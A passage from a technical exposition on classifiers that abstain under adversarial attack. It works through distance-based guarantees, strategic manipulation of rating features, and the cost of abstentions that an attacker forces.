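If the nearest training point of the correct class was at distance d before the attack, it is at most d + Lε away afterward. If τ is also at least d + Lε, the rule always gives the correct label, so the attacker can't force it to abstain.

If Lε = 0.5, r = 2 and d = 0.6, then after any attack a training point with the correct label is at most 1.1 away, and every training point with a wrong label is at least 1.5 away. Any τ up to 1.5 rules out a wrong label, and any τ between 1.1 and 1.5 also guarantees the correct one. But abstention adds nothing to the guarantee for this input, because the correct point is always closer and a plain nearest-neighbor classifier is therefore just as safe.

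It starts to matter when the attacker can move the features farther. In the table, r is still 2 and d is still 0.6, and τ is 0.7, just large enough for the classifier to answer on the unattacked input.

| Largest movement Lε | Correct point, at most | Wrong point, at least | Plain nearest neighbor | Thresholded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | always correct | correct or abstains |
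| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | may be wrong | correct or abstains |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | may be wrong | may be wrong |

Plain nearest neighbor is guaranteed to be correct for movements below (r − d)/2, or 0.7. If τ is lowered to just above d, the thresholded rule can avoid wrong labels for movements up to almost r − d, or 1.4. This is almost twice as far, in line with Tramèr's result on how much abstention can gain against attacks of limited size.

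A similar guarantee holds for abstaining near a decision boundary. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) let an ordinary classifier abstain on every input within a distance γ of its boundary. To get a wrong label, an attacker must then move an input γ past the boundary. With γ = ε/2, a correctly classified input is safe from attacks of size ε if it is more than ε/2 from the boundary. Without abstention, it would have to be more than ε away, so the gain is again a factor of two.

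Both guarantees depend on a quantity that is hard to compute for a large network. The guarantee for the nearest-neighbor rule depends on L, and the available upper bounds on L are usually far too large to be useful. Laidlaw and Feizi's guarantee depends on the distance to the decision boundary, which they estimate by running an attack on every incoming input. If that attack misses a nearby boundary, the classifier may answer when it should have abstained.

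The defender only needs a local bound that holds within ε of each test input, which can be much smaller than a single L for all possible inputs. Balcan and colleagues also mention relaxing the assumption to Hölder smoothness, which limits the movement to C·ε^a for some constant C and an exponent a of at most 1. This allows very steep stretching over tiny distances, and the guarantee still holds with C·ε^a in place of Lε. If a bound holds for only 99% of natural inputs, the guarantee still covers those inputs.

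### Unlabeled test inputs instead of random directions

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker choose the test inputs in any way, with no limit on the direction or size of the attack. The defender sees the whole batch, without labels, before answering. The classifier may abstain, and the guarantee limits both its errors on the test inputs and its abstentions on natural ones.

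The unlabeled test inputs help the defender decide where to abstain. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and in training all negative examples were below 3 and all positive examples were above 5. Any cutoff between 3 and 5 fits the training data. If the attacker fills the test batch with the number 4, a classifier that always answers may get all of these inputs wrong. The defender can see that many test inputs lie where cutoffs that fit the training data equally well disagree, and abstain on them. This rarely affects natural inputs, because few fall between 3 and 5.

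With a single cutoff, the defender could abstain between 3 and 5 without looking at the test batch. But in a richer family, the rules that fit the training data may disagree almost everywhere, and abstaining on every disagreement would leave almost nothing to answer. The defender can use the test inputs to identify which disagreements matter.

The method requires the defender to wait for a batch of inputs and to have a family of rules simple enough to learn from his training data. It also assumes that the input determines the label. This is reasonable for images, but it fails for feature vectors after a targeted attack, because a picture of a cat can then have the same features as a picture of a dog. The guarantee therefore does not fix a feature map that an attacker can manipulate, and the defender would have to work with the pixels, which need a much more complex family of rules.

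### Strategic classification

Balcan and colleagues also apply their model to strategic classification, where people or organizations change their observable features to get a better result. Their example is a public system that rates companies as good or bad places to work. If the system uses the ratio of managers to associates, a company can set this ratio to almost anything by changing job titles, without changing anyone's pay or duties.

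Several assumptions are more natural here than for images:

- A company can change a feature like this ratio by an enormous amount.
- It has only a few such quantities to manipulate, so n3 is small.
- If each quantity affects the features linearly, the reachable points form an exact subspace.
- The manipulation doesn't change whether the company is a good place to work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) assume that the designer of the classifier knows how each activity affects the features. Balcan and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know this and must publish the classifier before observing any manipulation. Treating the unknown effects as random represents this lack of knowledge. Suppose the system uses 12 features, a badly rated company can manipulate two quantities, and τ is one fifth of its distance to each of 500 well-rated companies. Its chance of success is then at most 500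 · (1/5)¹⁰, or about 0.005%. With only six features the bound is 80%, so the protection depends on having many more features than ways to manipulate them.

An attack's effect can be unknown without being random. The random-subspace model makes a new draw for every test point, but changing job titles affects every company's features in much the same way. In the extreme case, a robust error of 1% could therefore mean a 1% chance that every bad employer can cheat. Companies can also experiment and tell each other what works. If a designer knows that one particular feature is easy to manipulate, removing it protects better than any threshold.

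Abstention may also be unnecessary in this setting. No good employer wants to look bad, so the designer can make "bad" the default label, as in malware detection, although this is unfair to good companies that are unusual.

The model also leaves out a case that Kleinberg and Raghavan include, in which a company responds to the rating by actually treating its staff better. This changes the correct label, and a good system should reward the improvement. The thresholded rule might instead return "don't know" if the improved company no longer resembles any in the training data.

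### When the attacker wants an abstention

A badly rated company may be happy with "don't know", since no rating is better than a bad one. In the random-subspace model, it can always make the classifier abstain, and the robust error does not include these abstentions.

Laidlaw and Feizi explain why it is often reasonable not to penalize such abstentions. A medical system that is unsure can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop or ask a person to take over. These outcomes are much better than a wrong diagnosis or a misread sign. But they still have drawbacks, and an attacker who can cause them at will may not need to cause a misclassification. He could stop cars on a busy road, for example, or delay treatment by triggering needless tests.

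An attacker could also overwhelm the people who review abstentions. Suppose a service checks a million uploads a day and abstains on 3.3% of them, which sends 33,000 to reviewers. Adding 100,000 uploads designed to cause abstentions roughly quadruples the reviewers' workload. Harmful material may then wait longer for review, or the service's operators may feel pressure to raise its threshold.

The robust Chow objective can include this cost. As before, let q be the share of inputs under attack and a the cost of an abstention relative to a wrong label, with a below 1. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible causes a wrong label when he can and forces an abstention when he can't. Leaving aside natural errors, the expected cost per input is

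q·a + q·(1 − a)·E_adv + (1 − q)·a·D_nat.

The first term does not depend on τ, so no choice of threshold can reduce it. The other two terms have the same form as the original objective, but the weight on natural abstentions becomes

c = a·(1 − q) / (q·(1 − a)).

This is larger than the earlier value by a factor of 1/(1 − a). If an abstention is much less bad than an error, the difference is negligible. If an abstention is half as bad as an error, c doubles, and the defender should choose a higher threshold than if he ignored forced abstentions.

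For example, suppose that 10% of inputs are attacked in the CIFAR-10 setting with a robust error of 4.8% and a natural abstention rate of 3.3%. In this model, every attack on a linear classifier succeeds, so its expected loss is 0.1 per input. If an abstention counts as a hundredth of an error, the thresholded rule reduces this loss to about 0.006. If an abstention counts as half an error, the rule's loss is about 0.067, mostly from abstentions forced by attacks.

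In these models, the defender can prevent forced abstentions only by limiting how far the features can move. In the example with Lε = 0.5, a threshold between 1.1 and 1.5 guarantees a correct answer under every allowed attack. Without such a limit, the defender has to ensure that abstentions do little harm or that attackers have little reason to force them. A rating system could disclose that it was unable to rate a company, or follow every "don't know" with an audit.
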